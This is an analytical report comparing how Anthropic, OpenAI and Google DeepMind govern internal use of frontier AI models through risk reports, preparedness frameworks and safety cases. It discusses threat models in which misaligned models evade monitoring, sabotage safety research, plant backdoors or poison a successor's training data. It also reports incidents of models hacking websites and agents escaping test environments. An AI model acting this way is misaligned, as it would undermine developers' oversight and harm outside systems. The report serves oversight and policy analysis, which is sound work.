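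The board and the trust must approve a report themselves only if Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on what it calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the risks other developers' models already pose.

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions leave outsiders unable to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review in other cases. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete copy of the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The policy doesn't say what Anthropic must do if reviewers disagree with its conclusions.

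Staff provide another check. At least 200 employees must receive the full text of each report. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to receive it, but Anthropic changed the rule because it decided that some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe.

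### Plans and recommendations for the most capable models

In the table that separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, the difference is largest for models that can automate AI research:

| Concern | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models | Restrict staff so that not even the chief executive can get around the rules on internal use |
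| Misaligned models | Assess models systematically, including by examining their internal workings | Make a strong argument that models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by themselves |
| Outside checks | Have at least one independent reviewer comment on Risk Reports | Let third parties decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough |

Anthropic calls its logging plan "eyes on everything". It also wants AI to look for training data or processes that conflict with the constitution, its public document on how its models should behave. Good logging would probably make it possible to detect an executive's misuse of a model, but the recommended controls are meant to prevent that misuse, which is much harder in a company where that executive also approves the Risk Reports.

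In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the inclusion of the chief executive. He also seems to have concluded that Anthropic's own security must now protect against insider threats, but the policy itself is weaker than that. Anthropic plans to look for concerning behaviour by insiders, but the standard that even malicious insiders should gain no significant help is in the column for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own.

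Anthropic has started on some of its plans without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. By April 2026, it had launched the ambitious security research projects listed in the same row. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use of its frontier models. This monitoring is "offline", so it does not check each action as it happens. Anthropic was also still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

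### Mythos Preview and the 30-day rule

Anthropic began using its model Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an analysis of the model's misalignment risks, six weeks later, on 7 April. Whether Anthropic missed the 30-day deadline depends on when it determined that Mythos was in scope.

A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, examines this question. If Anthropic had determined on the first day that Mythos met the test for internal models, the risk discussion would have been due in late March. But Anthropic never stated whether Mythos met the test. It wrote that the overall misalignment risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models", while the test in its policy at the time was whether a model posed "significant risks above and beyond" those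 of its public models. A risk can be clearly higher than before and still very low, so Mythos may or may not have met the test.

The rule on fully autonomous research doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic reported that staff used Mythos widely in research and model training, sometimes without frequent human interaction, and extensively as an autonomous agent. The post's author guessed that Anthropic would not call this large-scale, fully autonomous research, but thought that calling it that wouldn't be a great stretch.

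The author was unsure whether Anthropic had broken the internal rule. The case against the company was stronger on a related rule for public deployment, because some outside partners had used Mythos for several weeks before 7 April. The post also reproduces an analysis by Claude Opus 4.6, which was more critical than the author about internal use. The analysis quotes Anthropic as conceding that it was not aware of the level of risk Mythos posed when it first deployed the model internally.

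The author proposed requiring the determination before internal use begins. Otherwise, a developer can postpone its deadline by postponing the determination. Anthropic revised the rule in the following months, replacing a confusing footnote with a direct reference to misalignment and automated research. It also now compares a model with all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. But version 3.4 still sets no deadline for the determination and doesn't define "significantly".

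### The published reports

The first *Risk Report* (2026), for February, included sections on how Anthropic monitors internal use. The most capable model it discussed was Opus 4.6, which was already public, so the report was out of date as a guide to internal risk as soon as staff had access to Mythos.

METR reviewed the risk report's section on automated research, although the policy did not require this review because no model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field was very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR published two versions of the review, the first of which assessed the report as METR originally received it. The finding above comes from the second,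 which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, so METR did not think those changes were enough.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. The 186-page report describes two unreleased models, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reviews what Anthropic disclosed about them. Model 1 is similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to use it widely inside or outside the company. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and is for internal use only.

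Model 2 is a good example of why a release-based rule can miss important models. On a general capabilities index it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimated at about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, the difference was much larger:

| Model | Score on substituting for researchers |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
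| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Anthropic described Model 2 as routine, telling Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models" that it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Risk Reports need to cover only the in-scope ones that staff are using on the coverage date, so the public doesn't know how many others exist.

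In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to Axios, the company also saw signs that its models were improving faster than before at automated research. It still rated the associated risk low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's security content, notes that Anthropic was noticeably less sure than before because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between strong models.

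Anthropic considered eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Six involve the model's position inside an AI company, and these include weakening safety research, hiding backdoors in code and poisoning a successor's training data. The other two are interfering with rival developers and interfering with governments.

The argument that these risks are low depends mainly on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning that they can't easily get around Anthropic's oversight. If that is true, a model that tried to cause serious harm would probably have to think about it a lot, and monitoring would catch it at least once. Anthropic accepts that if the claim about covert capabilities is wrong, many of its other claims fail too.

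Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true for now but doubted that Anthropic would notice a problem in time. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after the incidents at OpenAI. This is strong evidence against relying too heavily on detection, although Anthropic may have monitored testing differently from everyday internal work.

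*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also described agents that had access to sensitive resources and ran without monitoring or restrictions. It reported that Anthropic had not logged an agent that an employee was running. An argument that Anthropic would catch at least one sabotage attempt is weaker if its monitoring misses some of the places where agents run. Anthropic's plan to log everything would address this, but the August measures show that it was not yet doing so.

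Anthropic uses classifiers, which are automatic filters, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 to April 2026. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's rules was in force for most of those eleven months, and it allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users only if equivalent controls replaced them. Unless Anthropic had such controls on its contractors, it was falling short of its own standard without noticing.

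### The argument over the rewrite

Critics of the 2026 policy object that Anthropic has replaced duties it had to meet before using a model with disclosures it can make afterwards. The texts largely bear this out for misalignment:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can do all of an entry-level researcher's work | Anthropic determines that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed |
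| What Anthropic must show | It has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | What the risks are and whether the benefits justify them |
| Timing | Before further training or deployment, unless interim measures are good enough | Within 30 days of the determination, or in the next Risk Report |
| Audience | Board, trust and possibly the US government | The public, with redactions |

The change in what Anthropic must show may matter more than the change in timing. An honest report that the risks were still unacceptable would have failed the requirement in version 2.2, but it would satisfy the duty to report in version 3.4, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then decide what to do. The old rules also explicitly covered misuse by employees, but the current company commitments have no direct equivalent.

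But the critics' comparison can make the earlier policy look stronger than it was in practice. Anthropic never had to make the affirmative case, because it never determined that a model had crossed the relevant threshold while version 2.2 was in force. Even if it had been required to make the case, Anthropic could have kept it private. Under the old rules, the public would probably not have learned about Model 2, the unmonitored agents or the contractors.

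Mowshowitz had doubts about Risk Reports at first but wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was voluntarily disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. He still regretted the loss of promises made in advance. He expects Anthropic or another frontier developer to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it is below the threshold. If he is right, a threshold's exact wording matters less than the judgment of the people applying it, and publication gives outsiders some basis for assessing that judgment.

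Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly by arguing that pausing alone would let the least careful developer set the pace. It adds that the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest in persuading the US government to regulate. Since the rewrite, Anthropic no longer has to point to a reckless competitor before falling short of the standard it recommends.

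Competition is also a weaker reason for leaving internal safeguards optional than for refusing to pause. If Anthropic monitors its agents well, it lowers the chance that one of them sabotages its successors, whatever other companies do. Restrictions on internal models do slow research, and a developer that accepts them may fall behind. But writing an analysis before staff get access to a model is a much smaller burden than stopping development.

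For misalignment, the specific reason Anthropic gives for withholding a guarantee is that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It does not cite competition as the specific reason here. The risk of manipulated tests is a good reason to be cautious about claiming that a model is safe, and also a reason to want the analysis earlier, before such a model has months of access to the company's code and training data.

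The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends a stricter rule in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. It argues that a developer should write a risk report and explain why a model is safe to deploy whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to make the case for Mythos Preview in February instead of April. It knew less about the model then, so the case would probably have been less accurate, and Anthropic would have needed to update it as staff gained experience. But it would have had to decide whether Mythos was safe enough for internal use while it could still keep the model from most of its staff.

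## OpenAI: from rules about release to safeguards at each stage

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite turned several of its duties into disclosures. OpenAI, by contrast, has been adding safeguards for internal use, but has left most of them out of its framework. The framework's first version, from December 2023, limited which models OpenAI could deploy or develop further and barely covered internal use. The April 2025 version has a few clauses on internal use. The most detailed rules date from 2026 and appear in OpenAI's blog posts.

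### The beta framework's two scores

In the beta version, OpenAI (2023) planned to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each model would get two scores per category. For the pre-mitigation score, staff would test the model without safeguards, including versions of it trained further for a particular kind of misuse. For the post-mitigation score, they would run the same tests with the safeguards in place.

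The first score determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model against theft. The second determined whether OpenAI could deploy the model and whether it could keep developing it.

| Score before / after mitigation | Tighter security | Further development | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium / medium | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| High / medium | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| High / high | Yes | Allowed | Not allowed |
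| Critical / high | Yes | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Critical / critical | Yes | Only to improve safety | Not allowed |

For any model rated critical before mitigation, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

OpenAI could therefore go on developing a model that still scored high with its safeguards on, but could not deploy it. Whether employees could use such a model depended on what "deployment" meant, and OpenAI didn't define it. OpenAI listed "deploying only into restricted environments" as a possible security measure, so deployment apparently included running a model inside the company. But OpenAI also suggested that restricting deployment to trusted parties might lower a model's score. If employees counted as trusted parties, the company could have given them a high-scoring model and argued that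 the restriction had lowered the risk to medium.

That argument doesn't fit the way OpenAI planned to calculate the score. A list of approved users doesn't affect how well a model does in a test, so repeating the test would have produced the same result. OpenAI dropped the method in 2025, and the changelog for that version describes it as "flawed".

The gap was most obvious for model autonomy. A model scored high if it could do open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase, and OpenAI's example was a change to its own code that trained a new model. A model doing that is already in use inside the company. If such use counted as deployment, OpenAI could not have used the model this way until it had lowered the score. Otherwise, the only firm requirement was better security.

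The beta was clearer than its successor about testing unreleased models. OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better methods) had more than doubled. OpenAI would have had to test a model that passed this threshold even if it never planned to release the model. The team running the tests would also report to leadership and the board every month.

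### Which systems the 2025 version covers

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the paired scores with two separate reports, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. It kept only the High and Critical levels because it had not used Low and Medium in its work.

The scope clause in OpenAI's new version covers a new or updated deployment if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold and no existing safeguards report addresses the risks. Only the agent example, one of four in the clause, mentions internal use, and it is limited to significant agents that substantially advance the capability frontier.

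This extends coverage to internal use, but only narrowly. The example doesn't cover an internal agent that is only slightly better than the last one, or a model that staff use only as a chatbot, however capable it is. Both could still meet the general test, since the list is only illustrative, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

Much depends on how OpenAI measures the frontier, because an agent like Anthropic's Model 2 might be a substantial advance at substituting for researchers but a routine one on a general index.

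Every covered model must go through automated capability tests "prior to deployment". For an agent that OpenAI deploys only internally, this must mean before internal deployment, because there is no other deployment. On the most natural reading, OpenAI has promised to test significant new agents before it starts using them.

The rule for other unreleased models is looser than it was in 2023. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will choose "an appropriate checkpoint during development" and apply the framework to it. The introduction also mentions measuring capabilities during development. But the framework no longer has a fixed trigger, such as a doubling of effective compute, so this clause requires testing only if OpenAI already suspects a severe risk.

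### Why Critical safeguards start earlier

Under the basic rule summarised in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a system at Critical also needs them during development. The requirements differ because OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

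At the High capability level, most of the harms in OpenAI's table depend on outsiders getting access to the model, so OpenAI can wait until release to add safeguards against misuse.

A model at the Critical level could do severe harm before deployment, for example by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. This explains why the duty applies "irrespective of deployment plans", though OpenAI doesn't spell out the reasoning.

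In the section on Critical models, OpenAI also writes that its approach must hold up against malicious actors "either internal or external" and against misaligned models. Outside the security rules, this is the only passage in the framework that explicitly mentions malicious insiders.

OpenAI did not specify the safeguards for Critical. The framework's appendix gives examples only for High, and the table's Critical entries require OpenAI to stop further development until it has written standards for that level. This may not have seemed urgent in April 2025, since OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. But when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, it still linked to the 2025 version.

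### A High model that stays inside the company

The table of thresholds has a separate list of safeguards for each category. For a High model, the duties differ by how OpenAI uses it:

| High in | All uses | Added for large-scale internal deployment | Added for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls | None listed | Protection against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls | Protection against misalignment | Protection against misuse |
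| AI self-improvement | Security controls | None listed | None listed |

The security controls require OpenAI to limit staff access to the model according to their jobs and what they need to know, to log that access, and to review it regularly. But the table requires no protection against misuse by employees who have legitimate access. OpenAI could let them use a model that is High in biology without the refusals or filters it would need for customers.

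The general rule requires sufficient safeguards before any High system is "deployed", which might include internal deployment. The biology entry counts against this reading, because it requires misuse safeguards specifically "before external deployment", and it would be odd for the general rule to require the same safeguards months earlier. The self-improvement entry is harder to reconcile with the general rule on any reading, since it lists only security safeguards, and none for deployment.

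In November 2026, for example, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and for biology and chemistry, and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes. As the table is worded, the self-improvement rating added no safeguards, because the biology rating already required the same High security controls. Yet the self-improvement rating is the one most closely connected with work inside OpenAI.

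OpenAI also doesn't have to tell the public about a High model that it uses only internally. It promises to publish test results and its reasoning for "major deployments", and its practice has been to do so with each frontier release, but the clause doesn't mention internal models. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive information. Outside testing is at OpenAI's discretion. Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, requires sufficiently risky internal models to appear in a published Risk Report.

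### Misaligned models and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The cybersecurity entry's requirement for protection against misalignment is the framework's most specific rule on internal use. A dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, was about how to read its wording: whether every model at High in cybersecurity needs this protection in large-scale internal deployment, or only one that can also work alone for long periods.

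The doubt comes from two neighbouring columns of the table. In the column on safeguards, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no other condition. The reason, given in the column on risks, is that a model able to get past technical controls might, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction.

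On the stricter reading, the safeguards column contains the rule and the risk column only gives background. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity would then need the protection as soon as OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale. The other safeguards in the same entry, such as security controls, apply to every High model, and nothing in the layout suggests that this one is different.

On the looser reading, a safeguard is only necessary if the risk it addresses exists. OpenAI selects safeguards by first identifying how harm could plausibly happen in a given deployment. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of long tasks may have no plausible way to cause this harm. The framework's list of less mature risks offers some support for this reading, because there OpenAI links a report on misalignment safeguards to a model having both long-range autonomy and a High or Critical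 rating.

The stricter reading fits the text better. In its appendix, OpenAI lists five claims it could use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, and the first is that the model lacks the necessary autonomy:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The model can't carry out the harm alone | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| It applies human values in unfamiliar situations | Testers try to provoke deception or other harmful actions |
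| It follows instructions that rule out the harm | Large-scale tests or use in realistic settings |
| People and AI systems oversee what it does | Tests with a deliberately hostile agent |
| It lacks the access it would need | Attacks on the restrictions around it |

OpenAI lists weak autonomy as a way of meeting the requirement, which it would have little reason to do if weak autonomy exempted a model from it. Under the stricter reading, OpenAI must test the model's autonomy and include the evidence in its safeguards report, whereas the looser reading lets it skip the misalignment part of the report if it concludes that the model isn't autonomous enough. Outsiders would struggle to check that conclusion, because OpenAI has published no threshold for long-range autonomy and considered its own account of the threat immature.

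Both readings leave open how many employees or agents make an internal deployment "large-scale". A company could reasonably set the threshold at a pilot with fifty engineers or at access for all employees.

Once the requirement applies, OpenAI has considerable freedom in meeting it. At least one of the five claims must address each plausible route to severe harm that OpenAI knows of. For Heron, the report's hypothetical model, the claim about access would be strong in January, while the model is training in an isolated environment. By March, Heron is writing production code and reading internal documents, so its developer would have to rely much more on alignment and oversight.

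### From the framework to posts

OpenAI changed its approach over the summer of 2026. In July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had paused and then limited internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had not captured. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in and the early findings on Astra, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

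The company told reporters the same day that it was rewriting the framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin also reported that OpenAI now required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model, whether or not it planned to release them.

In its guidelines of 28 September, OpenAI called for safety documentation before "continuing" a frontier reinforcement learning run. That wording may allow a run to begin before the documentation exists. The guidelines would apply much more broadly than the framework, to every frontier run, whether or not the model is High or Critical. They cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

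OpenAI described these as initial guidelines and expected them to change. It also conceded that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI doesn't promise in the post to stop a run whose documentation falls short.

Such documentation would be useful for internal deployment even though it is about training. Heron's developer would have analysed the model's behaviour and safeguards before staff began using it in March. But the case for training in isolation can't simply be reused for staff access, because the model gains access to company systems in March.

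### The three stages of November

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article, summarises the protections that OpenAI's post of 18 November describes for each stage:

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
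| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

The most important addition of 2026 for internal use is probably the safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move between stages. The framework has no general rule that a frontier model must pass a review before employees start using it. But under the November account, Heron would need to pass one before March, even if it had no High capability and its developer never intended to release it.

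OpenAI puts a review at this point because a model in internal deployment can use the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, since the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run AI. Isolation can no longer be the main safeguard, so safety depends more on the model's alignment and on the controls around it.

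Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. According to 日本時事新聞, some tests check for specific failures, such as bypassing safety or security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex to measure how the new model tends to behave in similar situations. These tests are closer to everyday office work than tests of whether a model can build a pathogen, and they cover the model's behavior as well as its capabilities.

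Three further measures apply once staff have access. OpenAI runs its classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same configuration as for the public. It generally requires employees using Codex to use Auto-Review, which assesses potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user. It also monitors all use of frontier models at this stage. EconoTimes reported that by 18 November, monitoring covered every internal use involving tools. In early August, the rule had applied only to Astra.

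The classifiers close a gap in the framework's biology rules. The 2025 text requires protection against misuse only before external deployment, but according to the November account, an employee who asks a frontier model for help with a biological weapon should face the same filter as a customer.

The first section raised the question of how to classify a model that does real work but never leaves the research environment. OpenAI counts such work as research because it defines that stage by isolation. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, to show that research can involve larger set-ups than public products do.

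Those agents do real work for the company, so they count as internally deployed in this report. OpenAI doesn't class them that way, so they don't need to have passed its review for internal deployment. Instead, OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. These safeguards are a defensible way to contain a model that might try to act on the outside world. They are less useful when the model's research results are themselves the risk, for instance because they include flawed code that staff take out of isolation and use to train its successor.

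It is also unclear how demanding the review is. 日本時事新聞 writes that the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, with a board committee overseeing them, and neither news account mentions a score that a model must reach. A review that approved every model would fit this description. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that its standards can stop a release, but staff can still use a model that fails the standard for release.

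### What stands in the framework

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version remains current. The rewrite announced in August, the work on codifying safety cases and the continued use of the High and Critical ratings in November are consistent with this. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May did not replace the Preparedness Framework.

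The main requirements for internal use therefore come from two kinds of document:

| Subject | Framework, April 2025 | Posts, August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before staff use | Capability tests for significant new agents | Alignment and monitorability tests before a model leaves isolation |
| Approval | Safety Advisory Group reviews covered deployments, then leadership decides | Safety review before every stage |
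| Misuse by staff | No specific protection at High beyond security | Same cyber and biology classifiers as for the public |
| Misalignment | Protection for large-scale internal deployment at High in cybersecurity | Tests, monitoring and Auto-Review for frontier models generally |
| Monitoring | One possible safeguard among several | All internal use involving tools |
| Training | Safeguards during development at Critical | Documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, not yet codified |

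The difference matters if OpenAI changes its practice. If it switched off the biology classifiers for employees, it would contradict the November post but probably not breach the framework, at least for a model that was High in biology and not Critical in any category. But if it deployed an agent rated High in cybersecurity across the company with no protection against misalignment, critics could point to a specific clause it had broken, and the argument would be about what the clause meant, as it was with GPT-5.3-Codex.

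The framework also lets employees report possible violations, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to take corrective action if a report is substantiated. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and OpenAI reconsiders the whole document at least once a year. The November post sets out a separate procedure for incidents. Any employee can propose one for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This helps the public learn about failures, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to keeping a particular safeguard.

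These protections are weaker than they may sound. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can make decisions without the group, and has the final say on changes to the framework, although the board can reverse leadership's decisions. A determined chief executive could therefore remove a clause nearly as easily as a blog post. The clause still helps because someone would have to change it, and readers could compare the two versions.

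The difference also matters legally. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a regulator has a clearer basis for acting on a clause in the framework than on a practice described in a post. The state isn't relying only on companies' own texts, however. EconoTimes reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments, and was asking a court to order safeguards.

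The posts are far more specific than the framework, which makes it easier for an outsider to check what OpenAI does. The claim about "all internal uses involving tools" is either true or false on a given day, as is the claim that staff have the same classifiers as the public. The framework, by contrast, lets OpenAI decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could test the November claims within weeks but might argue about the April 2025 standard indefinitely. Moving the November rules into the framework would keep them checkable and make them harder to drop, and OpenAI could do that without first solving the difficult problem of writing a safety case.

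## Google DeepMind: safety cases for large-scale internal use

Google DeepMind had required safety cases for some internal uses of its models since September 2025, while OpenAI was still working out how to put them into its rules in late 2026. If a model reaches one of Google's capability levels for machine-learning research, staff need an approved safety case before using it for certain kinds of work. As written, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's for Risk Reports, which can come out after staff have started using a model. But it applies only to very capable models, and Google both writes and approves the safety case.

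### From general release to internal use

Google's first framework, from May 2024, had thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Google later described that version as focused mainly on misuse.

In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google added safety cases to the process. Staff would develop safeguards for a model at a critical level and write a safety case alongside them (Google DeepMind, 2025). The model could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had reviewed and approved the case. For Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, approval would have been due in June, not March.

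Version 2.0 also dealt with deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* mentions strategies for detecting and monitoring it. Google considered this part of the framework exploratory and based it on levels of "instrumental reasoning", meant as a warning that a model was starting to think deceptively.

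Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) extended the review to internal use. For models at the research levels, "large scale internal deployments" now needed an approved safety case, as did any external deployment. Flynn, King and Dragan explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that such models might act in ways nobody had directed, and that developers would probably build them into their own AI development.

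The section on misalignment was still much weaker. It had two levels:

| Level in version 3.0 | What the model can do | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning 1 | Might significantly undermine human control if Google adds no safeguards | Possibly monitor its written reasoning in high-stakes internal deployments |
| Instrumental reasoning 2 | Might do so even while Google monitors its outputs | Further research |

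Google called this section "illustrative only" and set no conditions for accepting the risk, so a model could reach either level without triggering a review.

### How the review works

The process starts when Google finds that a model has reached a research level. Staff develop safeguards, which may include limits on what the model can access, monitoring, audits and alignment training. They test the safeguards with automated evaluations and simulated attacks, and they consider threats in both internal and external deployment. Google doesn't specify which team writes the safety case or whether the people who built the model may write it.

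The case has to show that safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". Google gives no number for that level. It lists factors that staff could consider, such as how well the safeguards work, how the model tends to behave, how widely people will use it, and what would happen if someone switched a safeguard off. Staff can also allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment.

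Google's list for misuse includes a comparison with other companies' models. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can argue that its own release adds little risk. The list for research models omits this comparison, which makes sense because a rival's model isn't writing code inside Google. But the lists are only examples, so Google hasn't ruled the argument out.

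The decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function". In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added a one-paragraph section on governance. In it, the company says only that responsibilities are clearly defined and that the process includes legal, compliance and safety reviews, without naming a committee or executive. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, called the section thin and noted the limited external accountability.

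Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, but it is unclear whether this forum also decides on internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic say who makes these decisions, while outsiders can't tell whether Google's approvers answer to the people who want to use the model.

If the approvers reject a safety case, the internal deployment it covers cannot go ahead. Staff can improve the safeguards and try again, or perhaps propose a narrower use, since a deployment's scope affects its risk. Google can keep developing the model in the meantime, because it requires these safeguards only for deployment, "not further development".

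The public might never learn of the rejection, because Google doesn't promise to publish safety cases or to announce that one has failed. It does aim to share information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

Google may revise an approved safety case after incidents or other new evidence, and material changes go back to the approvers for review.

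### What version 3.1 changed

Version 3.0 did not specify how many users, agents or chips would make an internal deployment "large scale". In April 2026, Google replaced the phrase with "high-risk internal deployment". The new glossary defines this as use by Google employees that could enable severe threat scenarios. Examples of such use include building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research.

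This is probably a better test. Ten engineers who let a model rewrite the company's access controls could do more damage than 100,000 employees who use it to summarise meetings, and under the old wording the engineers might not have needed approval. But Google now has to judge which uses are high-risk, and employees can easily change how they use a general-purpose agent. Someone who gets access to Heron for ordinary coding may ask it to repair a training pipeline a week later, and Google doesn't explain whether that would need a new review.

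Google also tightened the conditions for accepting a model. Version 3.0 introduced them with "if, for example", which left room to accept a model on other grounds. Google removed "for example" in version 3.1. For misuse, however, Google now explicitly says that internal deployment does not require these safeguards, whereas the earlier text exempted only further development.

In the largest change, Google merged misalignment with machine-learning research and turned the lower instrumental-reasoning level, almost word for word, into the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. If its periodic assessments at this level find an unacceptable risk from internal use, Google will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The governance function must also accept the remaining risk before a high-risk internal deployment begins.

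| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses that need approval | General release | External deployment, and large-scale internal deployment at the research levels | External deployment, and high-risk internal deployment at the research or stealth levels |
| What the approvers review | Safety case | Safety case | Risk assessment, with a safety case at critical levels |
| Status of misalignment | Exploratory | Exploratory | Part of the approval process |

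The stealth level has lighter requirements than the research levels, since Google only has to write a risk assessment, not a full safety case. Google can also accept a model because it considers the model "very unlikely" to have the harmful tendencies associated with misalignment. It could then approve the model without showing that its safeguards would contain the model if that judgment were wrong.

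The merger also removed the higher instrumental-reasoning level, at which monitoring might no longer work. Google's change log doesn't mention the removal. The old level included no firm commitments, but without it the framework has no specific warning point for models that can evade monitoring.

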